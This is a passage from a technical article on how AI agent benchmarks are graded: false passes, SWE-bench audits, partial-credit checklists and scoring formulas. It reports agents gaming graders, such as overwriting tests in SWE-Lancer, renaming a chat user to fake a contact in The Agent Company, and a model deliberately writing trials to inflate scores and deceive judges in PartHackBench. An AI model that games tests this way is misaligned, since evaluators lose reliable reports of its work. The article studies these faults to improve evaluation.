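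The gap between these scores reflects wrong target cells as well as damage, because a single wrong target cell fails a workbook, and the financial modelling tasks average 1,164.5 target cells. To find out how often side effects caused the failure, we would also need the share of workbooks with every target cell correct.

An exact comparison is fair here because the experts designed each task to have a single solution. For tasks with several solutions, like the bookseller's, a grader can combine the two methods. It checks that the five requested changes have the necessary properties, then compares everything else with the original file, allowing only differences that the task requires or permits. *SWE-bench* does something similar with code. Some of its tests fail before the correct fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and are used to check whether the agent's patch broke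 something that used to work.

An agent can also reach a correct final state by a method that works only once. For example, it might type the revenue figures into the cells as fixed numbers when the user needs formulas that update with the prices. The first version of *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, tests each solution on several workbooks, with 2,729 files for 912 questions. A solution that depends on the values in one file will fail on the others.

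### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a wrong result that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a correct result that it rejects. Zhu and colleagues trace both errors to violations of two conditions. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Outcome validity means the grader reports a pass if and only if the task succeeded. An impossible task violates task validity, and an incomplete set of tests violates outcome validity.

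They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, tau-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The table shows some of the errors they measured, including one in CVE-Bench, which they used as a separate case study.

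| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | the agent can overwrite the tests | up to 100% without solving a task |
| tau-bench, airline tasks | an agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | 38% for doing nothing |
| CVE-Bench | the grader looks for a delay command in a log, not for evidence that it ran | 32.5% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | about 31 points too high |
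| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| WebArena (website tasks) | loose text matching and an unchecked model grader | 1.4–5.2% too high |

The tau-bench fault comes from requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is the same as the initial one for these requests, so an agent that returns empty responses passes. That agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. The grader could also require the agent to tell the customer that the change is impossible. Evaluators should run a do-nothing agent in any case, since it costs almost nothing and shows how much an agent can score without doing any work.

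The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are closer to the error in a normal evaluation because they come from real attempts at the tasks. The SWE-Lancer and tau-bench figures show what an agent could score by exploiting the fault, and an agent that attempts the tasks honestly would gain less.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacements

In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from *SWE-bench*. Three engineers had checked each candidate task for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, but faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

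In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

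OpenAI audited tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if none of the unaudited tasks are flawed, the 82 flawed tasks it found are 16% of the full 500. That is above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research group, estimated for SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. A pass on a flawed task like this can be evidence that the solution was in the model's training data.

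OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers found 249. The reviewers found tests that let incomplete work pass, tests that were too strict, and task descriptions that were incomplete or misleading.

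The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If agents could never pass a broken task, the maximum score would be about 70%, so the top model must have passed some broken tasks, equal to at least a tenth of the full set. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered hidden requirements.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, The Decoder reported. It switched to DeepSWE on 1 July 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI程式開發評測迎新標準* (林, 2026). DeepSWE has 113 tasks that its developer, the startup Datacurve, wrote from scratch to make it harder for models to find existing solutions. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* handles overly strict tests differently, by having an agent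 follow experts' recipes to write tests that fit each submitted solution. This avoids rejecting a function because of its name, but the grade depends on a model writing good tests.

Switching to another benchmark does not remove the need for an audit. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is especially useful because it shows whether the ranking of agents changes when the doubtful tasks are removed.

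### How grading errors change the pass rate

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share s of its trials. The grader wrongly passes a share a of the failures and wrongly fails a share b of the successes. Then

$$\text{measured pass rate}=s(1-b)+(1-s)a$$

If true success is 40%, false passes are 5% of failures, and false fails are 10% of successes, the measured rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39%. For 1,000 trials, the counts are:

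| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Task failed | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is off by only one percentage point because the 30 false passes nearly cancel the 40 false fails, but the grader still graded 70 trials incorrectly. A developer studying the failures to improve the agent would find that 40 of the 610 were correct work, and 30 of the 390 apparent successes would be bad examples to learn from.

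The errors stop cancelling when the agent gets better or worse. With the same grader, an agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time scores 13.5%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 73%. The measured gap is 59.5 points instead of 70, because these errors multiply every difference by 1 − a − b, here 0.85.

If the evaluator knows both error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

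$$s=\frac{\text{measured pass rate}-a}{1-a-b}$$

In the example, this gives (0.39 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.40. People can estimate the error rates by re-grading a random sample of trials. The correction works only if a and b apply to the agent being measured. An agent that looks for ways to edit the tests will have more false passes than one that doesn't, so a single correction for the whole leaderboard could be unfair.

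Published error rates don't always use these denominators. Noqta, a technology website, reports an audit in which Datacurve compared its own benchmark, DeepSWE, with SWE-Bench Pro, using 30 tasks from each and ten model configurations. A language model judged whether each patch did what the task asked. Noqta reports 8.5% false positives and 24.0% false negatives for SWE-Bench Pro, and says that roughly a third of trials received the wrong grade. The two rates add up to about a third, so they appear to be shares of all trials, rather than of failures and successes separately. If so, SWE-Bench Pro's reported pass rate was 15.5 points too low in this sample. The rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%, but Datacurve has an interest in this result and the judge was a model.

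### Whether work that passes is usable

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, may reject a patch that passes every test. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then reviewed its work on 15 of the issues and judged that none of it was ready to merge into the projects' main code.

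Only four of the reviewed patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing patch, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimates are rough and cover very few patches, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

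METR (2026) addressed some of these weaknesses in a larger study. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

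Some of these were false passes, because the patch did not fix the issue or broke other code, and the tests should have caught that. In others, the maintainers objected to the quality of the code, although the patch might have fixed the issue. Such a patch passes if success means fixing the issue but fails if it means producing code the project can merge, so an evaluator has to decide in advance which one the pass rate should measure.

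False fails were much rarer. METR also gave the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit seems to conflict with this result because it looked at the tasks that were hardest for OpenAI's model, where unfair tests are more likely.

METR does not conclude that agents can't produce mergeable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Test scores seemed to rise faster than approval rates, but the difference was small and uncertain when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

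Some newer benchmarks include maintainers' standards in the success condition. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents 150 coding tasks developed with more than 20 open-source maintainers. A solution passes only if it meets every "blocker", a criterion that a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says that the false positive rate is 81% lower, in relative terms, than on SWE-Bench Pro.

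### Strict passes and their critics

A strict binary pass matches what many users need. If four of the five changes to the bookseller's workbook are correct, the bookseller still has to find and fix the fifth, and may not know anything is wrong. A strict rule also gives an agent no credit for the easy parts of tasks it never finishes.

A pass/fail score can hide a lot of good work when an agent fails one trivial check. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, an agent can fill in more than a thousand cells correctly and still fail because of a single mismatch. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer's identity but fails to process the refund. This agent is clearly better than one that fails immediately, and Anthropic recommends partial credit to show the difference.

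The strength of this objection depends on the check. A wrong growth rate in a financial model can spread to every later figure, so one bad cell may well justify a fail, but a slightly different shade of yellow does not. If a check fails work that the user would accept, the evaluator should remove that check from the success condition and report it separately. FrontierCode does this by basing its pass rate only on blockers and also publishing a weighted quality score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a solution that violates a blocker gets zero on the quality score too, however good its style.

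Another compromise is to pass any work that meets most of the criteria. Ma and colleagues state on the *SpreadsheetBench 2* website that a score above 70% counts as correct for the benchmark's 24 chart tasks. (The paper calls the published result an average share of criteria, but all eight models' results are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the team counted tasks above a threshold.) This rule tolerates minor faults, but it treats all criteria as equally important. Under a 70% threshold, trial A of the workbook task would pass with 80%, even though the wrong rows are highlighted.

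In METR's study, the maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, as a percentage. They approved 68% of the human patches but rated about 85% of them at least 80% complete, so the final decision was partly a matter of taste. When METR counted every agent patch rated above 80% as a pass, the agents' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores, so strictness over the last details explains little of the gap between passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers.

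## Checking subtasks and giving partial credit

The subtask pass rate depends on how evaluators divide a task, whether they count finished work that the agent later undoes, and how they combine the results into one number. Evaluators who make these choices differently can give the same agent run very different scores.

### SheetRM's checklists

In the checklists that Chen and colleagues wrote for SheetRM, their spreadsheet benchmark, each item names a criterion, a sheet, an area of cells and the properties that the area should have. A program finds the area in the finished workbook and applies the criterion to it, so the grading involves no language model. In the same format, a checklist for the bookseller's workbook could look like this:

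| Criterion | Sheet | Area | Expected properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| values | Orders | A2:A301 | 300 order numbers, each appearing once |
| values | Orders | H2:H301 | price × quantity |
| fill colour | Orders | A2:H301 | filled in the rows of database books, unfilled elsewhere |
| pivot table | Monthly | whole sheet | months as rows, sum of revenue as values |
| chart | Monthly | whole sheet | plots the monthly totals |

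SheetRM has 317 tasks with 1,625 subtasks. Chen and colleagues built it from 41 workbooks in a public bank of Excel exam questions. GPT-4 proposed tasks for these workbooks, which produced 2,316 subtasks. Annotators tested the subtasks with code and in Excel, and the team removed near-duplicates and unreasonable requests before combining the rest into tasks.

Fixed cell areas are easy to check, but they assume a particular layout. If the agent puts the revenue in column I, the check on column H fails even though the figures are correct. Fixed areas can also make one subtask depend on another. If the agent leaves 12 duplicate orders in the sheet, the data run to row 313, and many correct revenue figures are not in the rows where the grader checks for them. Matching the figures by order number avoids this problem.

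### Order and dependence

*AgentBoard* breaks most of its goals into a fixed sequence of subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, the agent has to open the fridge, take out an egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. The researchers edited about 5% of the original problems so that each goal had only one possible sequence of subgoals, although an agent can still take detours between them.

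Office tasks rarely have a single correct order. The bookseller doesn't care whether the agent highlights the books before or after adding the revenue column, so the grader should accept the changes in any order. A grader that stopped at the first failed subtask would give trial A 2/5 instead of 4/5, because the wrong highlighting comes before the correct pivot table and chart. A fixed order makes sense when the instruction requires one, for example to get approval before sending a payment.

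Some subtasks use the results of others, so one mistake can cause several checks to fail. If the agent misreads the price of one book, the revenue for that order, the monthly total and the chart will all be wrong, and the agent passes only 2 of 5 subtasks. The grader could instead compare the pivot table with the agent's own revenue column, and the chart with the agent's own pivot table. Then only the revenue check fails, and the score is 4 of 5. An evaluator can record both scores, since the lower one better describes the workbook the bookseller receives and the higher one better describes what the agent can do.

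Missing work causes a similar problem. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents research a subject on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, failed 124 of the checks that look up parts of a file's structure. Of these failures, 84 came from a single task design, where its deck lacked the slide structure the user had requested. KNOWS labels checks "unmet dependency" when they could not run because something they needed was missing. These still count as failures, since the user doesn't have the work, but the label helps developers avoid mistaking one fault for many.

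### Results, steps and checks that pass at the start

A check can examine either the result of the agent's work or the steps it took. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares only the original PowerPoint file with the edited one, so its 120 tasks work equally well for agents that click through the program and agents that edit the file with code.

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) checks both the final state and the steps the agent took. Its 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and some checkpoints require the agent to visit a particular page or ask a simulated colleague for information. In its database tasks, *AgentBoard* accepts an answer only if the agent looked it up, which rules out guesses and memorised facts. Checking steps is useful when the user asked for the action itself or when an important action leaves no trace in the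 final state. Otherwise, it can fail an agent that did the job in a different way.

Checks on results can fail to detect cheating. In one trial of *The Agent Company*, an agent could not find the person it needed to contact in the chat program, so it renamed another user to match. A grader that only looks for a message to someone with the right name would accept this.

Some checks pass before the agent has done anything. If "all other cells are unchanged" is one of six equally weighted checks on the workbook, an agent that does nothing scores 1/6, or 17%. *ProCredit* (Ma et al.) counts only checks that fail in the initial state, so progress always starts at zero. But the subtask score then ignores damage to things that were correct at the start. To account for that damage, the evaluator can include the initially passing checks in the success condition for the whole task, or subtract points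 when they fail.

Even without such checks, some of the progress score may be very easy to earn. On the shopping tasks in *AgentBoard*, Llama 2 13B had a progress rate of 63.5% but completed only 10.8% of tasks. GPT-4, the best model at the time, had a progress rate of 76.5% and completed 39.0%. A progress rate of 60% on those tasks therefore shows little ability, and testing a very weak agent would have revealed that.

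### Programs and models as graders

Programs can check values, formulas and formatting, but not whether a picture suits a slide's topic. KNOWS uses programs where possible and language models for the rest. For each task, a person first made a correct file, and Claude Code drafted a grading program. The drafts always contained mistakes, so people corrected them using that file and then looked for remaining errors in Comet's work.

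An expert who had not written the grading programs then judged 100 steps independently. The programs agreed with the expert on 82% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate sample of 100 steps graded by models, agreement was 89% and kappa was 0.69. Because the samples contain different steps, this does not show that models grade better than programs.

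Small grading errors matter more when a task has many checks. KNOWS tasks have about 25 steps on average. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct steps at random, perfect work still gets 98% of its steps accepted on average, but it passes all 25 only about 60% of the time (0.98²⁵). A grader good enough for partial credit may therefore be too unreliable to decide whether an agent completed the whole task.

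### Grounded checklists

Writing a checklist for every task by hand takes a lot of work, and a model that writes one freely may leave out requirements. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) have people write a set of rules once, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 then applies to each task's instruction and official tests to write the checklist. Every item must quote the instruction word for word, and a program confirms that the quotation and any test the item refers to exist. The model does not see any agent's work while it writes the checklist. It produced 713 items for 87 tasks.

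A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the transcript of a trial and labels each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". It may use tool outputs and file contents as evidence, but not the agent's own claims. It abstains if the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. The score leaves out abstentions, and a second number gives the share of items that the model could decide:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes}+\text{no}} \qquad\qquad \text{evidence coverage}=\frac{\text{yes}+\text{no}}{\text{all items}}$$

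Suppose a checklist has eight items, and the judge answers "yes" to three, "no" to one and abstains on four. If abstentions are excluded, the score is 75% and the coverage is 50%. If they counted as failures, the score would be 37.5%. Excluding them avoids treating missing evidence as a mistake, but an agent that shows little of its work can then get a high score from very few items, so the score should always be reported with the coverage.

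For some tasks, transcripts contain too little evidence for the judge to assess. Qin and colleagues also tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, comparing pairs of trials in which one succeeded and the other failed at the same task. The judge abstained on 42.1% of items, and 58 of the 74 pairs it could score were ties.

A transcript can also look better than the outcome. In a task on analysing sales with pivot tables, the judge accepted all nine items in one trial, but the official tests rejected the saved file. To prevent a perfect score in such cases, Qin and colleagues calculate a second score that includes the official result as a tenth item, which gives 9/10 here. That score still doesn't show which part of the file is wrong. For a workbook, it is better to check each subtask in the saved file.

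The judge also misses some wrong evidence. In 218 cases where it had answered "yes", the researchers replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but incorrect value. The judge changed its answer to "no" in 73.5% of cases, abstained in 4.6%, and still answered "yes" in the remaining 22%.

### Agreement with human ratings

In 2024, *AgentBoard* reported a correlation above 0.95 between its progress rate and human ratings on every task type tested. The raters assessed 60 trials for each of eight task types and chose 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% without seeing the automatic score. All four raters were among the paper's authors, who had also written the subgoals. They probably shared an idea of what counts as progress that an outside user might not have.

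Gandhi and colleagues asked annotators to create PowerPoint files with different amounts of the work done, from none to all of it. The automatic scores put the files in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.77. But agreement was much better at the ends of the scale than in the middle:

| Category intended by the annotator | Expected score | Share of files scored in that range |
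|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0 | 100% |
| Some progress | above 0 and below 0.5 | 44% |
| Significant progress | from 0.5 to below 1 | 62% |
| Perfect completion | 1 | 89% |

Files that are easy to classify raise the overall correlation. Partial credit is most useful for the two middle categories, but there the scores often conflicted with the annotators' judgments of whether a file was more or less than half finished. Gandhi and colleagues corrected faults in the rubrics after this test, so the final versions may be somewhat better. Other evaluators can also prepare several partly finished workbooks and check that the scores make sense before testing an agent.

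Agreement was lower for the grounded checklists, where people rated real agents' work. Five annotators assessed 96 trials from 12 tasks before seeing the checklists. When they preferred one of two trials of the same task, the checklist score agreed with them 73% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that gave each trial a single overall score and 57% for a generic checklist with the same five questions for every task. The rank correlation with the annotators' progress ratings was only 0.38 for the grounded checklists and 0.22 for the overall score.

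Part of the reason may be that the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement on overall progress was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. They also saw only transcripts, and on average rated trials that failed the official tests 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for trials that passed. Since people can't reliably tell from a transcript whether the work succeeded, their ratings are a weak standard for judging an automatic score. A better study would give annotators the finished files.

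### Work that the agent later undoes

An agent can complete a subtask and then spoil it. Suppose it makes the first four changes to the workbook correctly and copies the monthly totals to a plain table. It then clears all formatting, which removes the highlighting, and deletes the pivot table. Finally it draws a correct chart from the copied totals. The subtask score depends on which state counts:

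| Rule | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | subtasks complete at the end | 3/5 |
| Best state | most subtasks complete at any one time | 4/5 |
| Ever completed | subtasks complete at some time | 5/5 |

Under the last rule, the agent gets full marks for a workbook that lacks two of the five changes.

The progress rate in *AgentBoard* uses the best state. For a task with K subgoals, the progress after step t is

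$$r_t=\max_{0\le i\le t}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i,g_k)$$

where f is 1 if state sᵢ matches subgoal gₖ and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, the progress rate can never fall. An agent that reaches three of four subgoals and then undoes two of them keeps its 75%.

Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *PartHackBench*, measured how much this kind of historical credit can inflate scores. They compared pairs of trials that ended with equal progress, so that a higher score couldn't be due to the agent having done more of the work. A program replayed both trials and accepted the pair only if exactly the same conditions held at the end and the agent was responsible for the same ones.

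For example, two trials might both end with two of three conditions met, although in one the agent had briefly met all three. A current-state score gives both trials 2/3. A best-state score gives 1 to the trial that briefly met all three, which inflates its score by 1/3, and leaves the other at 2/3.

The researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to write trials that would get inflated scores and gave it three attempts per task. It produced a valid pair for 15 of the 18 held-out tasks. In a second test, they undid at least one completed condition in each of 14 honest trials to see whether the score would fall.

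| Scoring method | Mean inflation over 15 pairs | Reversals detected |
|---|---|---|
| Best state reached | 0.252 | 0 of 14 |
| DeepSeek as judge | 0.022 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, with its own checklist | 0.017 | 12 of 14 |
| Current state | 0 | 14 of 14 |

Inflation under best-state scoring exceeded 0.10 in 10 of the 15 pairs. The model judges did much better, but those trials targeted the best-state score. When DeepSeek wrote trials to deceive each judge directly, mean inflation rose to 0.069 for the DeepSeek judge and 0.048 for the Gemini judge.

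The current-state scoring results follow from the design, so they aren't an experimental finding. Both trials in a pair must meet the same conditions at the end, so any score that depends only on those conditions must be the same for both. Likewise, a best-state score can't fall when the agent undoes something. A real checklist may leave out a condition or test it badly, and current-state scoring does not protect against that.

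The setting is also small and artificial. Each task has three to five conditions, and there are no networks, random failures or open-ended browsing. A model wrote the inflated trials on purpose, so Yang and colleagues can show that historical credit is exploitable, but not how often ordinary agents benefit from it by accident. On the 18 honest trials, the best-state and current-state scores both matched true progress exactly.

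Current-state scoring is a good default because the user receives only the final state. It also suits training. In *ProCredit*, Ma and colleagues reward each turn in proportion to the change in the share of checks passed. The rewards add up to the final share minus the initial one, so an agent that completes a subtask and then undoes it earns no net reward for it.

If a subtask is meant to be temporary, the agent should still get credit for it after its effect is undone. For example, an agent that opens the fridge to take out an egg may close the door afterwards, and it shouldn't lose credit for opening it. The evaluator can check temporary steps in the transcript and check the final state for everything that must last.

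### Averages and weights

After checking the subtasks, the evaluator can either average the shares for each trial, which gives the macro average, or pool all subtasks, which gives the micro average. With d subtasks completed out of m in a trial, and M subtasks in all trials together, the micro average can be written as

$$\frac{d_1+\dots+d_N}{M}=\frac{m_1}{M}\cdot\frac{d_1}{m_1}+\dots+\frac{m_N}{M}\cdot\frac{d_N}{m_N}$$

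This is an average of the same shares, but weighted by the number of subtasks. The choice of average can change which agent comes first:

| Agent | Short task | Long task | Macro average | Micro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 of 2 | 3 of 10 | 65% | 42% |
| Y | 1 of 2 | 6 of 10 | 55% | 58% |

The macro average is usually the better main figure, because a task's number of subtasks often reflects how finely someone divided it rather than how important it is. The micro average makes sense if every subtask represents a similar amount of work.

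The same problem occurs within a task. In trial B of the workbook task, the workbook lacks the pivot table and the chart, so it scores 3 of 5. If the evaluator uses four checks for the pivot table and three for the chart, the same workbook scores 3 of 10. Dividing a subtask into more checks gives it more weight, even if the evaluator didn't intend this.

Explicit weights make this decision visible. In *The Agent Company*, Xu and colleagues gave each checkpoint points according to its importance. Someone who had not created the tasks then reviewed the points for consistency across tasks. Such weights are still judgments, so it is worth checking whether the ranking of agents changes when every checkpoint counts equally.

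### A bonus for finishing the task

*The Agent Company* combines partial and full completion in one score:

$$\text{score}=0.5\times\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}+0.5\times\text{full completion}$$

Full completion is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent with 80% of the points gets 0.40, and one with all of them gets 1. This rewards finishing the task, but very different agents can end up with the same average:

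| Agent | Average share of points | Tasks completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does 80% of every task | 80% | 0% | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40 |
| Completes 40% of tasks, does nothing on the rest | 40% | 40% | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40 |

Someone who needs finished work would have to do the last part of every task themselves with the first agent, while the second agent would finish four tasks in ten. A combined score hides this difference, so the evaluator should publish its two parts separately.

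Readers can recover the missing part if the evaluator publishes the completion rate. The best agent in *The Agent Company*, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Its average share of points was therefore 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3%. Completed tasks contribute 30.3 percentage points of this, and the other 18.0 come from the 69.7% of tasks that it failed, on which it earned an average of 26% of the available points. The agent was probably far from finishing most of the tasks it failed, although its score of 39.3% might suggest that it often came close.

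### Four measures in KNOWS

KNOWS divides each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into steps. A slide deck might have one checkpoint for the title slide, with separate steps for the font, the colour and the presenter's name. Suppose a task has C checkpoints, and checkpoint j has S steps, of which k are correct. Besides the success rate, which requires every step to be correct, Gill and colleagues define three partial measures:

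$$\text{ASC}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\mathbf{1}[k_j=S_j] \qquad \text{ACF}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\frac{k_j}{S_j} \qquad \text{SF}=\frac{\sum_j k_j}{\sum_j S_j}$$

Average successful checkpoints (ASC) gives credit only for checkpoints with no mistakes, while the average checkpoint fraction (ACF) also gives partial credit within a checkpoint. The step fraction (SF) is the share of all steps the agent gets right, pooled across checkpoints. The table applies these metrics to a made-up task with two checkpoints, where the agent gets 2 of 2 steps right in the first and 4 of 8 in the second. The other columns show Comet's results on the whole benchmark and on one slide deck.

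| Measure | Made-up task | Comet, all tasks | Comet, one slide deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| ASC | 50% | 35.4% | 14% |
| ACF | 75% | 70.0% | 54% |
| SF | 60% | 64.7% | 59% |

Gill and colleagues list the measures from strictest to loosest, but only part of this order always holds. The success rate can't exceed ASC, and ASC can't exceed ACF. SF can be higher or lower than ACF, depending on whether the agent does better on long or short checkpoints. SF was lower than ACF for Comet overall but higher for the slide deck.

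That deck had more than half of its steps right, yet the researchers describe it as a visual mess and practically unusable. Its ASC of 14% reflects this better, because a slide with one badly placed element loses credit for the whole checkpoint. But ASC can be too harsh when checkpoints are long, since one trivial mistake can cancel the credit for many correct steps.

The choice of measure can also reverse a close ranking. GPT-5.5 without screenshots scored 20.6% on ASC, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with screenshots at 16.7%. On ACF, Opus was slightly ahead, 42.5% to 41.9%. Opus got about as much right overall, but its correct steps fell in the same checkpoint less often.

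### Critical checks

An ordinary average can give credit for the rest of the work even when one mistake makes it worthless. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several websites, divides checks into critical and non-critical ones. Under a rule called "gate-then-average", a group of checks scores zero if any critical check fails. Otherwise, its score is the average of the non-critical checks, or 1 if there are none.

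Gandhi and colleagues object that the rule gives no credit for real progress. In one of their PowerPoint tasks, an agent had to add a circle to a diagram, put it in the right place and update a related diagram. It added the circle but did neither of the other things, and gate-then-average would have given it zero. They use a different formula:

$$\text{score}=\max\bigl(0,\ \bar{s}_{\text{critical}}-0.3\,(1-\bar{s}_{\text{non-critical}})\bigr)$$

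Here the first average is the share of critical checks passed, and the agent can lose at most 0.3 for failing non-critical ones. For the bookseller's workbook, suppose the five requested changes are critical, and two non-critical checks test whether the columns are wide enough to read and whether the chart has a title.

| Workbook | Critical | Non-critical | Plain average | Gate-then-average | *PPT-EVAL* formula |
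|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, columns already readable | 0 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong rows highlighted, otherwise tidy | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 86% | 0% | 80% |
| All changes correct but untidy | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 71% | 0% | 70% |
| All correct and tidy | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Unlike a plain average, both rules with critical checks give the untouched workbook zero. But gate-then-average also gives zero to the untidy workbook with all five changes, because only the non-critical checks affect the score once the critical ones have passed. An evaluator who uses this rule should at least include the critical checks in the final average.

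The *PPT-EVAL* formula has a weakness too. It ranks the workbook with the wrong rows highlighted above the untidy one that contains everything the bookseller asked for. This can happen because the maximum penalty of 0.3 is larger than the 0.2 an agent loses for failing one of five critical checks. For every complete workbook to rank above every incomplete one, the maximum penalty must be smaller than 1 divided by the number of critical checks.

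These rules also depend on labeling the critical checks correctly. In *CAP*, a language model does this when it writes the grading program, and one wrong label can change a score from high to zero. Even with these rules, partial scores and full success ranked the agents differently. Comet had the highest partial score, 48%, but fully completed only 6% of tasks, while Manus, another commercial agent, had a partial score of 23% and completed 8%. The difference in full success is small, but judged by partial scores alone, Comet would look about twice as good.

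## How subtask success relates to full-task success

An agent that completes 90% of its subtasks may finish far fewer than 90% of its tasks. With five subtasks per task, the end-to-end pass rate can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on whether the failures are spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few.

### What a subtask rate implies

Suppose every task has n subtasks and a trial passes exactly when the agent completes all of them. Let q be the subtask pass rate and P the end-to-end pass rate. Each passing trial has a subtask share of 1. Each failed trial lacks at least one subtask, so its share is at most 1 − 1/n. Averaging over all trials gives

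$$P\ \le\ q\ \le\ P+(1-P)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

and solving for P gives

$$1-n(1-q)\ \le\ P\ \le\ q$$

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

P can reach either limit. Suppose an agent tries the bookseller's workbook task 100 times and makes 450 of the 500 requested changes. If it gets only the highlighting wrong in 50 trials, those 50 trials fail and P is 50%. If it can't open the workbook in 10 trials and does everything correctly in the other 90, P is 90%.

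If all subtasks are equally hard and succeed independently of each other, the pass rate is

$$P=q^n$$

which is 59% here. The table shows how quickly this falls as tasks get more subtasks.

| Subtask pass rate | Subtasks per task | Lowest possible P | P if independent | Highest possible P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 98% | 5 | 90% | 90% | 98% |
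| 90% | 27 | 0% | 6% | 90% |
| 98% | 27 | 46% | 58% | 98% |

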